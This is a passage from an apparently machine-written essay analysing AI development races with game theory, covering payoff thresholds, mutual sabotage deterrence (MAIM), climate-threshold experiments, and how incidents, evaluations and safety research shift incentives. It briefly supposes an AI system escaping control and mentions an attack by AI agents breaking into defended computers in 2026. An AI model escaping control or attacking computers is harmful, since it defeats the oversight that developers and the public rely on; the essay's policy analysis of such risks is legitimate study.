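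- Above 78%, safe work spreads without regulation. This is the compliance zone.

At the first boundary, the risk cancels the extra speed, since 1.5 × (1 − 0.33) is about 1. The second boundary is higher because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe one.

The dilemma zone contains both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. If we ignore the small earnings before the prize, T exceeds R up to a risk of 67%, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma from 33% to 67%. From 67% to 78% it is an assurance game in which racing is risk-dominant. Developers need a penalty in the lower range, but enough assurance about each other could be sufficient in the upper one. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even in the compliance zone, though a less likely one.

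With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who works unsafely and wins. The advice changes again when the prize is distant, because earnings along the way then matter more than winning. Han and colleagues find that under some conditions developers are then too cautious for the common good.

A regulator would therefore need to know the risk, the speed advantage and the time left, none of which anyone has measured well. Later work by Han's group, which Abraham and colleagues cite, examined rewards and sanctions between developers. The laboratory race that Domingos and Han reported in 2026 also gave some evidence against the theory. Its three levels of risk correspond to the three zones, but they made little difference to how people played.

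### Penalties from a rival

Where no government can punish both sides, each might punish the other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed this, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance, so capable states would probably threaten to sabotage such a project. With the right precautions, these threats could become a stable deterrent, which the proposal calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that MAIM also requires each country to limit AI development at home.

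According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the attacks could range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes. They favour deterrence over racing because it slows both sides down.

In the two-prize model, a 40% chance of losing 20 points to sabotage is equivalent to a penalty of 8 points. If the attacks also created a risk of war that lowered each country's payoff by 7 points, c would rise to 32 and q* would fall to 25%. This would be a strong deterrent if it worked, but if both countries raced anyway, each would get 20 points instead of 35.

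A country would carry out the threat of sabotage only if it expected to do better than by racing too, which is worth 35 points. Sabotage that was certain to restore mutual restraint would bring 60, so the country would accept an expected loss of up to 25 points from retaliation. If sabotage had only a 50% chance of success, it would accept at most 12.5. The threat's credibility therefore depends on both how likely sabotage is to work and how frightened the country is.

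Critics doubt that it would. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and one of them later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat isn't credible because neither country could carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether a country could sabotage a project repeatedly and whether governments would develop the methods in time.

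The threat also needs a clear line that rivals can see each other crossing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal implies. Deterrence weakens if a hidden project escapes punishment or if a country that is holding back is attacked by mistake. If such errors lower a restrained country's payoff by 3 points on average, a penalty of 8 on racers deters only as much as a penalty of 5 would without them, and q* rises from 32% to 44%.

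Sabotage works as a deterrent only if security is mediocre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that projects must be secure enough to keep their technology from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival states to watch and damage them. Companies that protect their models well would therefore undermine the deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

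In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford summarises the premise as the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. Believing this makes a country more willing to attack, for fear of being dominated, but it also makes winning more valuable. If the gap between the prizes doubled, m would be 32, and a penalty of 8 would leave the required confidence at 96%.

### A danger whose location is known

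A catastrophe is a penalty for racing, but people respond to it only to the extent that they believe in it. Economists have used a game modelled on climate change to study what kind of uncertainty weakens that response.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, members proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

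Eight of the ten groups reached the target and avoided the catastrophe. When the size of the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold was uncertain and could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups bought about 80 on average, and all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe.

This happens because uncertainty about the threshold changes what a player gains by buying more chips. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others have bought 135, a member who buys the last 15 spends €6 and avoids losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 that every chip pays, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the players are in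 a prisoner's dilemma.

The theory predicts that the game changes when the range is about 16 chips wide. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five ranges, with ten groups in each.

| Threshold (chips) | Predicted game | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
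| 150 | assurance game | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | assurance game | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | prisoner's dilemma | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | prisoner's dilemma | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | prisoner's dilemma | none | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escape. The results in the first and last rows match the 2012 figures so closely that they probably come from the same groups, and therefore shouldn't count as a replication.

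AI developers are much less certain than any of these players about where the danger begins. If control might fail with the next generation of models or not for another five generations, each company can tell itself that one more model adds only a little risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the same temptation to cheat slightly made restraint harder when states could choose any level of risk.

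But the 16-chip limit applies only to a €15 loss. The range of uncertainty players can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss, so a €95 loss would keep the game an assurance game even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. People who expect AI to cause human extinction might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty about when it would happen. The experiments offered no prize for coming first, though, and such a prize would make restraint harder.

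A late warning may help less than early certainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups of six paid into a fund over ten rounds. Some groups knew they needed $120, while others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned a narrower range, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

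By the end, 90% of the fully informed groups had raised $120, compared with 70% of the groups given the precise warning, 40% of those given the vague warning and 30% of those that stayed uncertain. The precise warning clearly raised later contributions, but with ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70% and 30% was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given the precise warning raised the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

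### Incidents and evaluations

Developers learn about the danger from accidents and from tests of their models. Suppose two developers think c is equally likely to be 10 or 40. Their average estimate is 25, so q*, the confidence each needs that the other will show restraint, is 64%. Then an AI system escapes control, which they consider three times as likely to happen if c is 40 than if it is 10. Their estimate rises to 32.5 and q* falls to 49%, which makes restraint risk-dominant.

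Reassuring results have the opposite effect. After a clean evaluation that is three times as likely if c is 10, the estimate falls to 17.5 and q* rises to 91%. After a second, independent clean evaluation, the estimate falls to 13, which is less than m, so the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma even though the true danger may not have changed.

An incident changes the game only if both sides draw the same lesson from it, since a developer that still sees little danger will race and its rival will race in response. Abraham and colleagues therefore think cooperation depends on both sides assessing the risk similarly and each knowing that the other does. A public accident is better at creating this shared understanding than a confidential test. But a rival may blame the accident on the company's carelessness and conclude that its own project is safe.

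Incidents can also make winning the race look more valuable. An AI that breaks into well-defended computers is evidence of danger, but also of what its owner could do with it. If m and c both rose by half, q* would stay the same. The attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 helped prompt Amodei's call for a slowdown, but a government reading the same reports might have decided it needed such agents of its own.

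### How safety research can restart a race

Real improvements in safety can have the same effect as reassuring tests. Suppose new methods cut c from 25 to 12. T rises from 51 to 64, above the 60 points from mutual restraint, so the assurance game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers who had been holding back now race and get 48 points each, 12 fewer than before. If they had already been racing, each would have gained 13 points.

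The damage is greatest when c ends just below 16, since each developer then drops from 60 points to about 44. If further progress brought c down to zero, racing would do no harm and both would get 60 again. Partial progress is therefore the most dangerous outcome, at least in a one-shot race. Restraint holds up better when rivals can respond to each other. At δ = 0.8, the same fall in c would raise q* only from 13% to 27%.

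This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that faster safety progress favours restraint, but the two models differ in what safety research changes. In the two-prize model, it makes racing less dangerous but doesn't help a developer that holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restrained firms develop as fast as safety research allows, so faster research lets them develop faster without any danger. It also makes racing less dangerous, but under the model's assumptions about risk, the first effect is stronger.

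In the earlier example, the risk of disaster had to exceed about 10% a year for restraint to be worthwhile, because racing made profits grow 10 percentage points faster. If faster safety research halved that advantage, a risk above about 5% would be enough.

The two-prize model can include both effects. Suppose the new methods cut c to 12 but also let restrained developers build useful systems sooner, raising R from 60 to 70. Against a restrained rival, restraint is then worth 6 points more than racing, and the game remains an assurance game with a required confidence of 73%. Any increase in R of more than 4 points would prevent the return to a prisoner's dilemma.

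Safety methods therefore affect a race in different ways. A quick fix that a reckless developer can add at the last minute mainly lowers c, which makes racing less deadly and more tempting. A method that helps only developers who build and test carefully makes restraint easier. It mainly raises R, and may also raise x, the chance that a careful developer wins.
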